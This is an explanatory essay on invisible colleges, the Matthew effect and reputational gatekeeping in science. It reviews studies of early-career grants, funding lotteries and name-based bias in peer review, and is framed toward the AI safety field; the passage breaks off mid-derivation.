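# Invisible colleges, the Matthew effect and reputational gatekeeping in small scientific fields, and what carries over to AI safety

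## What do "invisible college", "Matthew effect" and "gatekeeping" mean?

Scientists decide whether their colleagues' papers are published, whether their projects are funded and whether they are hired. In a large discipline, different people usually make these decisions, and many of them don't know the applicant. In a small field, the same few people may referee a researcher's papers, sit on the panel that funds her, run the institute that employs her and be her friends. One bad relationship can then count against her in several decisions at once. One person's praise can also count several times, because the editor, the donor and the hiring committee may all have asked that person.

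In the sociology of science, an invisible college is an informal network of productive researchers in one specialty who exchange work and news directly, across institutions. The Matthew effect is the tendency of recognition and resources to go disproportionately to those who already have them, beyond what their work merits. A gatekeeper is a person who decides who gets access to publication, money, jobs or an audience. These are distinct. An invisible college can be active and friendly without keeping anyone out, and a gatekeeper may be a stranger to everyone she judges. The Matthew effect doesn't require a network, since readers who have never met a famous author can produce it just by remembering her name.

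All three terms bear on AI safety, a young research field that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. A few philanthropic donors fund much of the field, and part of its work happens on web forums. The three concepts, and most of the evidence for them, come from older sciences.

### Universalism and the Matthew effect

In a 1942 essay, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described universalism as one of the norms of science. It requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes it. Its opposite, particularism, is judging work by who produced it or by that person's ties to the judge. The essay also alluded to advantages that pile up for some people without any demonstrated difference in ability. Merton recalled in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that he then left this idea alone for almost 25 years.

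In the early 1960s, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. Merton drew on her transcripts in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) and named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what little they have.

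The laureates had noticed the Matthew effect mainly in joint papers by a well-known and a little-known scientist, where readers remember the familiar name. They had also noticed it when two people independently made the same discovery and the better-known one got the recognition. In both situations the two scientists' work is roughly equal in quality, so a difference in credit is hard to attribute to merit. Merton found the laureates unusually believable because they were describing an injustice that had benefited them. One physicist, as a young man, had watched a famous colleague get credit for something that he himself had also worked out. By the time of the interview, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

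This evidence is still testimony. It shows that eminent scientists saw the pattern, and the sociologist Warren Hagstrom collected similar reports from less eminent ones, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The closest Merton's two essays come to a measurement is a comparison of two papers by the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby. They did the work together, published the papers back to back in one journal issue and alternated the order of their names. Lewontin was then much better known among population geneticists, and the paper that listed him first received about 525 citations, against 310 for the other. Lewontin and Hubby called this a clear-cut Matthew effect. It is a little less clear-cut than that because Hubby's paper described a method, while Lewontin's gave the results of applying it to natural populations, and population geneticists may have had more use for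 the results.

Merton's own article is another example. He wrote in 1973 that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that she should have been the article's co-author.

Merton's 1968 article includes a qualification that matters for small fields, which is that honours can be unequal even when nobody misjudges anyone. The French Academy fixed its membership at forty, so Descartes, Molière and Proust never sat in it. Merton called the position of those who deserve a place when none is left "the forty-first chair". If a field has three fellowships and ten good applicants, seven of them will miss out however fair the panel is.

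The other qualification is that famous names help readers choose what to read. Chemists can read only a small part of the chemistry literature, about half of one percent of the articles by one count Merton cites. In a survey of psychologists, 15 to 23 percent of their choices of article were attributed to who wrote them. Choosing by name is reasonable if eminent people have earned their standing by doing important work, but it misses important papers by unknown authors and can turn into plain deference. Merton retells the story of a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that reached a committee of the British Association without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

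At that point the Matthew effect breaches universalism and becomes gatekeeping. In 1968 Merton thought that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees behave like Rayleigh's committee, and that the subject was still one of "anecdote and heavily motivated gossip".

### What Price and Crane measured, and what they inferred

The term "invisible college" goes back to the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, revived it in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. He argued that as science grew, nobody could follow the literature of a whole field, so researchers relied on groups of up to about a hundred people, small enough to run on personal acquaintance. Members sent each other papers long before publication and travelled a circuit of research centres and summer schools. *Invisible college* (Harvey, 2012) quotes Price as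 saying that within a few years "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else" in the specialty. Membership also conferred prestige. Price thought such groups should be encouraged and their travel made easier. But he also warned, in a passage reprinted in *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin, 1985), that a built-in feedback kept increasing their power, and that fields and countries without such a circuit could lose out.

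Price had numbers only for citations. Price (1965) reported that recent papers form clumps, with many citations within each clump and few between clumps, and that a typical clump contains the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. He thought one could often identify the clump with the field's invisible college. That is an inference, because people can cite each other without being acquainted, and those who read the same papers may not do each other favours.

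In 1966 Price and Donald Beaver published a study of collaboration inside one such group. Garfield (2005), in a note on *Price DJD and Beaver DD*, pointed out that the acknowledgements in Price's expanded book did not mention that Beaver was the paper's co-author.

For her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges*, the sociologist Diana Crane studied 102 authors in a mathematical specialty and 221 in rural sociology. She counted their publications and sent them questionnaires about their contacts. In both specialties she found a network in which a small number of very productive scientists linked separate groups of collaborators. These few did much of the recruiting, influenced many of the others, and accounted for a large share of the publications and new ideas.

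Crane's larger claim was that such networks make knowledge grow. She argued that a field with an invisible college grows along a logistic curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, while a field without personal contact grows in a straight line. Hagstrom, reviewing the book, objected that straight or exponential lines fitted most of her graphs just as well. Chubin reports other critics' complaint that the shape of the curve depends on which papers the analyst counts as part of the specialty. Even a good fit would not show which causes which, since people have more reason to talk when a lot is happening in their field. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) called her model "highly speculative" and her data very limited, and noted that she had described change over time from studies made at a single point in time. She also thought that most later work had borne out her ideas.

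In *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact*, Danús, Dinneen and colleagues (2026) used the acknowledgements in journal articles as a record of who helps whom informally. Scholars outside this network of acknowledgements had lower publication impact, and the acknowledgements recorded support that lists of co-authors miss. They are also better evidence of acquaintance than citations are. The study does not settle how much the help improves the papers, and how much scholars who write better papers attract more help.

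None of this shows that invisible colleges shut people out. Crane held that a true invisible college is open to ideas from elsewhere. She contrasted it with a "school", which she compared to a religious sect. In a school, disciples uncritically accept a leader's system and may found their own journal so that referees from other areas never see their work. The economist Paul David later made a different distinction in *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'* (1997). He separated open communication among members from openness to new members of a different background, and argued that the two have different consequences for what a group comes to believe. A field can have one without the other, as when its members argue freely and share everything but all entered the field by the same few routes.

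Whether Price's circuits also held formal power is a separate question, and the best-known attempt to answer it contradicted Price. Nicholas Mullins was one of the few researchers at the small conference in Price's office at Yale where the study of invisible colleges began. His *Invisible colleges as science elites* (Mullins, 1985) examined the committees that advised the American government on science and found no sign of an elite in who was selected or how long they served. The only long-term advisers were people who sat on a committee because of the office they held. Mullins concluded that these groups could not have been stations on Price's circuit. He suggested that the impression of elite control may have arisen because the committees grew fast between 1957 and 1966 and then stopped growing, while the supply of eligible scientists changed, which would make it another example of the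 forty-first chair.

Mullins's result is good evidence against the idea that one closed circle runs a nation's science. It is weaker evidence about a single specialty, where an editor looking for a referee may have thirty candidates and know all of them.

### Merit, past reward and ties

In a variety of disciplines, according to Merton, some 5 or 6 percent of publishing scientists produce about half of the papers. Suppose grants and posts in a small field are just as concentrated. This could happen in at least three ways. The judges may choose the best work each time, treat an earlier prize as a reason to award the next one, or back people they know.

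Invisible colleges, the Matthew effect and gatekeeping look much the same from outside. Of 55 American Nobel laureates, 34 had worked as young scientists under earlier laureates. Merton read this as a sign that great scientists pass on a sense of which problems matter. The figure would be just as high if famous laboratories chose the ablest students, or if laureates spoke up for their own pupils.

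A simple model shows how much past rewards alone can affect later ones. Two equally able researchers, Anna and Ben, start with one award each. Each new award goes to one of them with a probability equal to that person's share of the awards so far. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after a version in which someone draws a coloured ball from an urn, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour.

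Anna has a 1/2 chance of winning the first new award. If she wins it, she holds two awards out of three, so she has a 2/3 chance of winning the next. Her chance of winning both is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Her chance of winning neither is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for winning exactly one. More generally, any particular sequence of *n* new awards in which Anna wins *k* has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying these gives 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*, so every split of the new awards is equally likely.

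In the long run, Anna's share of the awards is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Anna and Ben each have a 20 percent chance of ending up with at least four fifths of the awards, so there is a 40 percent chance that one of them does, even though they are equally good and neither has a friend on the panel. A very unequal record therefore does not prove unequal merit or favouritism.

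The effect of luck depends heavily on how many awards people already have when the process starts. If Anna and Ben had each started with ten, the chance that one of them ends with four fifths or more of the awards would drop from 40 percent to about 0.3 percent. Luck of this kind is mostly a problem where people have short records, as they do in a new field.

A different panel might ignore past awards but have a fixed leaning, so that Anna wins each time with the same probability. If that probability is drawn at random once, before the first award, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, then each possible sequence of winners has exactly the same probability as it has in the urn. The leaning might come from a real difference in ability or from an old friendship. An outsider who knows only who won each award therefore cannot tell whether past awards, ability or friendship produced the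 results, even with records from a thousand pairs.

Real careers differ from the urn in at least two ways. First, the gaps do not widen for ever, and Merton expected countervailing processes to slow them at some point. Second, merit can change. An award pays for equipment, assistants and time, so someone who got lucky at the start may be doing better work ten years later, and a panel that judges by quality alone will then go on rewarding the early luck. To separate merit from early luck, reputation and connections, a researcher needs evidence beyond the list of winners, such as reviews of the same manuscript with and without its author's name, a record of who knew whom on the panel, or data on applicants who won or lost an early grant largely by chance.

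## Does winning an early grant cause later success?

In almost every grant competition, some people win or lose largely by chance. A panel scores and ranks the proposals, then funds them from the top until the money runs out. If it runs out after the fortieth proposal, the forty-first gets nothing, even if it scored only a few hundredths of a point lower. Sociologists and economists have followed applicants on both sides of such cutoffs for years to find out whether the grant itself changed their careers.

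### The comparison at the funding line

If a panel judges well, its winners are better on average than its losers and would have done better later even without the money. Close to the funding line, this difference in quality nearly disappears, but the difference in funding does not. A jump in later success at the line is therefore hard to attribute to merit. Statisticians call this comparison regression discontinuity. If *Y* is a later outcome, *s* the score and *c* the line, the estimated effect is the average of *Y* as *s* approaches *c* from above, minus the average of *Y* as *s* approaches *c* from below.

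The method assumes that everything else affecting a career changes smoothly with the score across the funding line. This fails if someone can move a particular applicant over the line. A panel member who knows where the money will run out might lift a friend from forty-first place to fortieth, and applicants just above the line would then be better connected as well as better funded. Researchers usually check whether the two groups had similar records before the decision, and whether suspiciously many scores sit just above the line. Counting scores can't detect a swap of two names, though, because the number of applicants on each side stays the same.

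Panel rankings contain a lot of chance. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an analysis by Graves and colleagues of 2,705 Australian applications, of which 620 won grants. When Graves and colleagues simulated different draws of reviewers, 59 percent of the winners sometimes lost, and only 9 percent of all the applications won every time. Scores are informative over a wider range, however. In Wang's own study of 10,625 papers rejected by a computer-science conference, the papers with the highest average scores later received more citations than papers chosen by lottery would have. It is therefore much safer to compare the highest-ranked losers with the lowest-ranked winners than to compare the top half of a list with the bottom half, although the estimate is noisy because few people fall within such a narrow band.

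Some agencies don't follow the scores strictly and may fund a proposal below the line because it suits a priority, or skip one above it. Researchers then use a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of funding. Suppose crossing the line raises the chance of a grant from 10 to 85 percent, and the chance of a later professorship by 6 percentage points. The estimated effect of the grant is then 6/0.75 = 8 percentage points for applicants whose funding depended on which side of the line they fell on. The method also assumes that landing above the line affects a career only through the grant.

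In both versions, the result holds only for applicants near the funding line. The top-ranked applicant has no equally good counterpart who went without a grant, so we can't tell from these data how losing would have affected her. She might have found the money elsewhere within months, and the bottom-ranked applicant might have made little use of a grant.

### The Dutch early-career grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied the method to the Veni, a €250,000 grant that the Dutch research council NWO gives to recent PhD graduates. NWO used a strict cutoff, so every winner had a higher score than every loser. The council received just over 4,000 proposals between 2002 and 2008, according to the University of Amsterdam, where Bol works. Bol and colleagues compared applicants one or two places above the cutoff with those one or two places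 below.

Over the next eight years, the applicants just above the line won more than twice as much grant money, not counting the Veni itself, as those just below it. The gap was about €40,000 per person after four years and about €180,000 after eight. The later grants were about the same size for both groups, but the early winners got them more often. In NWO's competition for mid-career researchers, 26 percent of those just above the line won a grant, compared with 10 percent of those just below. By 2018, 28 percent of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers.

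The causal reading is persuasive because a difference of a couple of places in the ranking mattered little for later success unless the funding line fell between them. Applicants one or two places above the line had about the same later success in winning grants as those three or four places above it, and the same was true of neighbouring groups of applicants below the line.

Bol and colleagues also concluded that the Matthew effect plays a dominant role in funding inequality. The best applicants ended up with about €450,000 more than the worst, and €180,000 is 40 percent of that. This reasoning assumes that a Veni would have been worth about as much to the best and worst applicants as it was to those in the middle, near the funding line.

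The grant did not make its winners more productive, at least by the usual measures. Publications, citations and the h-index, which combines the two, were higher for better-ranked applicants but did not jump at the funding cutoff. A good part of the funding gap came from losers who stopped applying. Of the narrow winners, 59 percent entered the mid-career competition, compared with 40 percent of the narrow losers. Bol and colleagues found that losers leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain the difference.

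Dividing wins by applications gives a success rate of 44 percent for the early winners and 25 percent for the early losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of all early losers would have won instead of 10, closing about 5 points of the 16-point gap between the groups. If the additional applicants had succeeded at the winners' rate, the gap would have closed by about 8 points. The early losers' lower application rate therefore accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap in mid-career grants.

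The rest came from how submitted applications fared. Bol and colleagues think that panels judge someone more favourably for having won before, but they also mention that a grant may give its holder time to write a better proposal. The success rates don't show which explanation is right, because people who reapply after losing may differ from those who reapply after winning.

### American applicants who lost and then did better

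Other researchers had already found that grants do little for output. In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications for standard research grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent, which implies about 14 publications without the grant. Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to researchers who miss out on NIH money getting funding elsewhere. If they are right, the study measured the value of an NIH grant compared with the next best source of money, and we can learn little from it about a field with no alternative funding.

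*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) reported that junior scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant went on to publish higher-impact papers than those who narrowly won one. The study compared 623 applicants just below the funding line with 561 just above it, all of whom had applied for the same type of grant between 1990 and 2005. The two groups were similar on ten measures from before the decision, including their publications, their citations and the share of women. Over the next ten years, both groups published about the same number of papers per person. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the narrow losers' papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the narrow winners' papers. Using a fuzzy regression discontinuity, the study estimated that narrowly losing added 9.67 citations per paper,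 with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

These figures cover only people who later applied for or received another NIH grant. Narrowly losing also led to a 12.6 percent chance of leaving the NIH system for good, estimated by the same method. If the people who left were weaker, those who stayed would look better on average even if no one had improved.

Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners who had many publications but few highly cited ones, until equal shares of both groups remained. This biased the comparison in the winners' favor, but the losers still did better. Wang and colleagues concluded that weeding out explained at most part of the difference, and that failure seemed to have improved the people who persevered. They found that changes of topic, collaborators and institution did not explain the improvement. The losers may have worked harder after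 being rejected, but Wang and colleagues had no data on effort.

The Dutch and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Bol and colleagues tracked funding and academic posts, and their citation counts included applicants who had stopped competing. Wang and colleagues tracked the citations of applicants who remained. A rejected applicant can lose money and standing and still write better papers afterwards. The funding gaps do differ between the two countries. Among the Americans who stayed, narrow losers received nearly $0.3 million less from the NIH than narrow winners in the first five years, but the gap was gone in the next five. In the Netherlands, it was still growing after eight years. One NWO scheme was the main source of funding for young Dutch scientists, which may have made an early loss harder to recover from.

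### Fourteen programmes at six funders

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated both analyses on a single dataset of 109,624 applications to fourteen programmes at six funders, three in Canada and one each in Austria, Luxembourg and Britain. Their paper, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, is a preprint that the journal eLife published with its reviewers' reports.

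Of the applicants who won an early-career grant, 26 percent later won another from the same funder, compared with 15 percent of those who lost. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the overall gap therefore comes from differences between the applicants rather than from the grant.

Even the small remaining gap is uncertain. Traag and colleagues estimate a probability of about 9 percent that it is zero or reversed. Their sample of 1,699 applicants near the funding line is far too small to reliably detect a gap of this size. A study needs about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 18 percent at the usual significance level.

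The funders also differed. In Luxembourg, 46 percent of those just above the line won later funding, against 14 percent of those just below. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research the result was reversed, with 38 percent just above and 50 percent just below. Traag and colleagues point out that Luxembourg's fund encourages follow-up applications, and that the Canadian agency offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants who missed out. At most of the funders, the difference near the line was small enough to be due to chance. In its announcement, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true*, the Research on Research Institute, which ran the study, reports the effect "across all funders and countries". That is too strong, since at the Austrian fund even the raw figures favoured the early losers, 23 percent of whom won later grants, against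 16 percent of the early winners.

Traag and colleagues also modeled all the applications statistically to learn about applicants further from the line. They estimated each applicant's unobserved quality from citations and review scores, then compared early winners with early losers of the same estimated quality. For an average applicant, the chance of applying again within five years was 36 percent after a win and 29 percent after a loss. Reviewers did not give earlier winners higher scores. If anything, the scores were slightly lower, though this depended on the funder and the model's assumptions.

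In these programmes, the advantage of an early grant seems to come mainly from winners being more likely to apply again. One of eLife's reviewers found the evidence for a general Matthew effect very convincing, but that evidence depends on the model. If ambitious people both win grants and keep applying, and their ambition doesn't show in their citations or review scores, the model will count the effect of ambition as an effect of winning.

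Suppose that 36 percent of early winners and 29 percent of early losers apply again, and that panels fund half of each group. Then 18 percent of the early winners get a second grant, and 14.5 percent of the early losers get their first. The early winners are about 24 percent more likely to be funded in the second round, although the panels treated everyone alike. Someone who saw only the list of grants could mistake this gap for favouritism. Hiding past awards from the panels would not change it, but persuading more losers to reapply would narrow it. Both Bol and Traag suggest that funders tell applicants who just missed the cutoff how close they came.

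The Dutch figures don't completely fit this picture, since early winners there also did better once they had applied. NWO was not among the six funders, and its panels may have behaved differently.

### Why losers who return may look better

Traag and colleagues repeated the American analysis and found the same pattern near the line. They measured citations relative to the average paper of the same field and year. Among people who reapplied five years later, those just below the line had scored 6.35 in the meantime, compared with 3.90 for those just above. But among everyone near the line, including people who never reapplied, winners and losers had nearly the same citation impact after the first decision.

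Traag and colleagues suspect collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Selecting people by its value can make those two look related even when neither affects the other. Here the collider is reapplying, which depends on whether someone won the first time and probably also on how well their research has gone since.

Comparing only the people who reapply for grants can make an early rejection look good for research even if it improved nobody's work. Suppose 100 people just above the funding line and 100 just below it go on to do equally good work, and each group is ranked separately from 1, the most cited, to 100. If 36 winners reapply regardless of how their research is going, but only the 29 most cited losers do, the losers who reapply have an average rank of 15, while the winners who reapply have an average rank of about 50.

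The same example shows why removing weak winners may not solve the problem. Leaving out the seven least cited of the 36 winners leaves 29 people on each side. The remaining winners still have an average rank of only about 41, because most of the best winners never reapplied, so they were never in the comparison. Real losers don't select themselves this neatly, but milder self-selection would bias the result in the same direction.

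Some evidence directly supports this account. Among the reapplicants near the line, the losers already had slightly higher citation rates before the first decision (4.79 against 4.24). The rejection can't have caused that difference, though it is small enough that it could be due to chance. Traag and colleagues also report that the setback effect did not appear at any funder when they used a ten-year window instead of a five-year one. One reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* went further and read its supplementary results as showing that the Austrian fund alone produced the effect.

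None of this refutes the American study, because the NIH was not one of the six funders and Wang and colleagues did find the effect over ten years. They also found no difference in earlier records between the winners and losers who stayed, although that check would miss people who stayed because a paper did well after the rejection. They got the same result when they defined staying as continuing to publish instead of continuing to apply to the NIH. The decision to reapply therefore can't explain the result alone, but whether people continue to publish may also depend on both the grant and how their research is going. Collider bias is the simpler explanation, and the evidence that rejection improves anyone is weak.

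The replication has two other weaknesses, which also affect its results on later funding. Most of the programmes had no fixed score cutoff, because panels discussed the scores before deciding. Traag and colleagues therefore estimated the cutoff in each round and used the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. Whatever influenced the panels' decisions on those applications, such as a preference for applicants of a certain age, might have influenced later funding decisions too. The researchers also couldn't follow applicants from one funder to another. An unsuccessful applicant who moved abroad or got money from another agency was counted as not reapplying, which would make an early win look more valuable than it was.

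### Lotteries among fundable proposals

Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding line requires assuming that chance decided who got the grant. A funder can make this true by running a partial lottery, in which reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund and the funder draws lots among them. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have tried this. Most funders that use partial lotteries draw among all proposals above a quality threshold, not just those in a narrow band, so their results can apply to fundable applicants in general.

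*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used the New Zealand lottery as a randomised trial, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate (95 percent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and were cited at 1.06 times the losers' rate (0.79 to 1.43). These results are compatible with no effect, with the 7 percent effect that Jacob and Lefgren found, and with effects several times as large in either direction. Philip Clarke, a co-author, called the results inconclusive in a summary from HERC, a health economics research centre at Oxford. The published results concern research output, so they don't show whether winners went on to win more grants.

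The British Academy has used a lottery for its small research grants, of about £10,000 each, since 2022. The clearest change so far is in who applies. The number of applicants rose by about 70 percent, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes and estimated an increase of about 500 applicants a year. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 percent of awards, but also from 13 to 19 percent of applications, so most of their gain came from applying more rather than from better odds once they had applied.

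The Austrian fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which started in 2019, combines a lottery with anonymous applications. Its evaluator, Vingre, reports in *Funding high-risk research* that funding there depends less on applicants' past citations than in the fund's ordinary grants, and that the citations of funded projects vary more. The programme also asks for risky proposals, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to the lottery.

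Lotteries have so far done little to settle whether an early grant causes later success. The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because three years were too short to judge the research outcomes of grants that last up to two years. The number of entrants also limits how small an effect the trial can detect. Roughly 660 people enter each draw, about 60 percent of some 1,100 applicants. Detecting an effect as large as the Dutch one, 26 percent against 10, would take fewer than 200 people, so one round could be enough once careers have had time to develop. Detecting a difference between 20 and 18 percent would take about 18 rounds, even if half the entrants won.

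A lottery may also weaken the effect that researchers want to measure. The academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that rejected applicants had become more accepting of the outcome. Someone who passes review but loses the draw knows that the panel considered her work good enough, so she may be more willing to apply again than someone the panel rejected.

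## Does a famous name get work a better reception?

An early grant gives its winner money and time as well as a line on her CV, so researchers can't attribute its effects to reputation alone. To isolate the effect of reputation, they have to keep a piece of work the same and change only what readers know about its author. The committee that rejected Lord Rayleigh's unsigned manuscript did this by accident with one paper, and researchers have since run several larger experiments.

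### Old papers by newly honoured scientists

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, examined papers that biomedical scientists had published before becoming investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American foundation. The appointment is a great honour and comes with a large research budget. The budget may improve a scientist's later papers but not those already in print, so if an old paper gains citations after the appointment, the likely reason is that people now notice its author or think more highly of her.

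The study paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. The two papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal in the same year, had about the same number of authors, and had been cited at nearly the same rate until the appointment.

Overall, the appointment raised citations only slightly. The gain was clearest in the 549 pairs of papers published the year before the appointment. In these pairs, the appointee's paper received about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, compared with an average total of 68 for the control papers. Azoulay and colleagues call this relatively small, since it moves a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile, but it is still a 35 percent increase.

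The gain was larger for papers in less prestigious journals, on newer topics or drawing on several fields, and for scientists who were younger or less cited when HHMI chose them. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a name matters more when people are unsure how good the work is. Another explanation is that the matching works worst for recent papers. A paper a few months old has hardly any citations, so an equal count is weak evidence that two papers are equally good. If the HHMI committee picked people whose latest work looked important, those papers might have drawn more citations even without the award.

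Still, the study's design is stricter than usual. When it compared papers that HHMI appointees wrote after their appointment with papers by scientists who had similar records, the appointees' papers received 12 percent more citations. That advantage shrank by more than a third when both papers had to come from the same journal.

### What reviewers do with a name

A more direct test is to send reviewers the same manuscript under different names. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university with 42 citations. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the cleanest part of the experiment, the invitation named no author, and each reviewer's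 copy of the manuscript named Smith, Inoua or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate, even though these were the same in every version. Huber and colleagues doubt that friendship explains the higher marks, since few reviewers are likely to have known Smith personally, and the reviews were anonymous, so reviewers could not have used them to win his favour.

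The effect is very large, but it was measured on a single manuscript with an extreme contrast between two authors. Reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly on whether to reject the paper, so a name could easily sway the decision. A name might have mattered less for a clearly excellent or clearly bad paper.

The author's name also affected whether researchers agreed to review the paper. Of those who answered the invitation, 38.5 percent accepted when it named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named no author and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they accepted judged it less harshly than those who found out later, which offset part of his disadvantage.

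A conference study can cover many papers instead of one, but it doesn't compare identical copies under different names. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, randomly divided a computer-science conference's reviewers into a single-blind pool, which saw authors' names and affiliations, and a double-blind pool, which did not. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each pool. Authors counted as famous if they had at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 publications overall, and 81 of the papers had such an author.

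Among papers that the double-blind reviewers had scored equally, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive single-blind review by 1.63, which would raise a 30 percent chance to 41 percent. The multiplier was 1.58 for authors from top universities and 2.10 for authors from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Two of the three researchers who ran the study worked at Google.

These multipliers may be too high. The scores of two double-blind reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so their average is a rough measure of quality. If famous authors' papers were better in ways those two reviewers missed, single-blind reviewers would have rated them higher than the average predicts even if they had ignored the names. Comparing which papers reviewers asked to read is more reliable, because reviewers were assigned to the pools at random. Those who could see names asked for fewer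 papers and slightly favoured ones from top universities and companies.

### Internet standards and the missing names

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a proposal, called an Internet Draft, which stays on a public server for six months while people discuss it on mailing lists and at meetings. Its authors then revise it or let it expire. Editors and a steering group of long-time participants decide what the IETF finally publishes. Of the four settings, this one is most similar to the web forums where some AI safety research appears.

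In the early 2000s, the IETF received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each. An email announced each one with its title, authors and abstract. When submissions piled up before a meeting, the clerks who typed these emails often replaced some of the names with "et al." Anyone who opened the draft could still see the full list on its first page.

Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used this habit to study 3,719 drafts that people submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003. They counted an author as high-status if he or she had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job somewhat like editing a journal. In their simplest model, 15.6 percent of drafts with a chair among the authors were published when the announcement named everyone, compared with 3.9 percent when "et al." hid the chair's name. For drafts without a chair, the figures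 were 5.5 percent with all names listed and 0.4 percent with "et al."

Drafts announced with "et al." generally did worse, probably because many came in during the rush before a meeting. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore subtracted the drop for ordinary authors, 5.1 percentage points, from the drop for chairs, 11.7 points, which left 6.6 points as the effect of the chair's name. That is about two thirds of the 10.1-point advantage that chairs had when all names were visible. The journal version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at up to three quarters.

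The estimate depends on very few drafts. "Et al." hid a chair's name on only about 127, and a publication rate of 3.9 percent works out to 5 of those. The same model would predict about 13 if the name had made no difference.

The subtraction also assumes that the rush lowered every draft's chances by the same number of percentage points. Ordinary authors' chances started at only 5.5 percent and fell by 93 percent, while the chairs' chances fell by 75 percent. If the rush had cut everyone's chances by the same proportion, these figures would show no benefit from a chair's name.

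A fuller model that accounts for when each draft was submitted is more convincing. In that model, the general penalty for "et al." falls to 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. Authors with more previous IETF publications still had an advantage, and hiding their names removed roughly three quarters of it. Hiding that someone was a chair made almost no further difference, so readers may have been responding more to an author's record than to the position of chair.

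Simcoe and Waguespack also tracked what happened between announcement and publication. The average draft came up on 1.4 mailing lists and went through 1.9 versions. When a chair's name was hidden, a draft came up on about 0.5 fewer lists and went through about 0.6 fewer versions. This suggests that a known name attracts a draft's first few readers, whose comments lead to a revised version with a better chance of publication. Two equally good drafts may then end up differing in quality because people helped to improve only one of them.

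Names seemed to matter less once the community had decided that a topic deserved attention. Working groups had often commissioned drafts themselves, and the IETF published 47 percent of working-group drafts, compared with 7 percent of the others. Simcoe and Waguespack found no effect of hiding a chair's name on working-group drafts, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 15 percentage points in either direction.

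### When a name is honest evidence

Favouring known authors can be reasonable if they earned their reputations with good work. How much a name should count depends partly on how carefully the reader has read the paper.

Suppose an author's papers vary in quality around an average *m* with variance *τ*², and a reader's impression *s* of one paper equals its true quality plus an error with variance *σ*². If quality and error are both normally distributed, the reader's best estimate of the paper's quality is *wm* + (1 − *w*)*s*, where *w* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) is the weight the reader should give the author's reputation.

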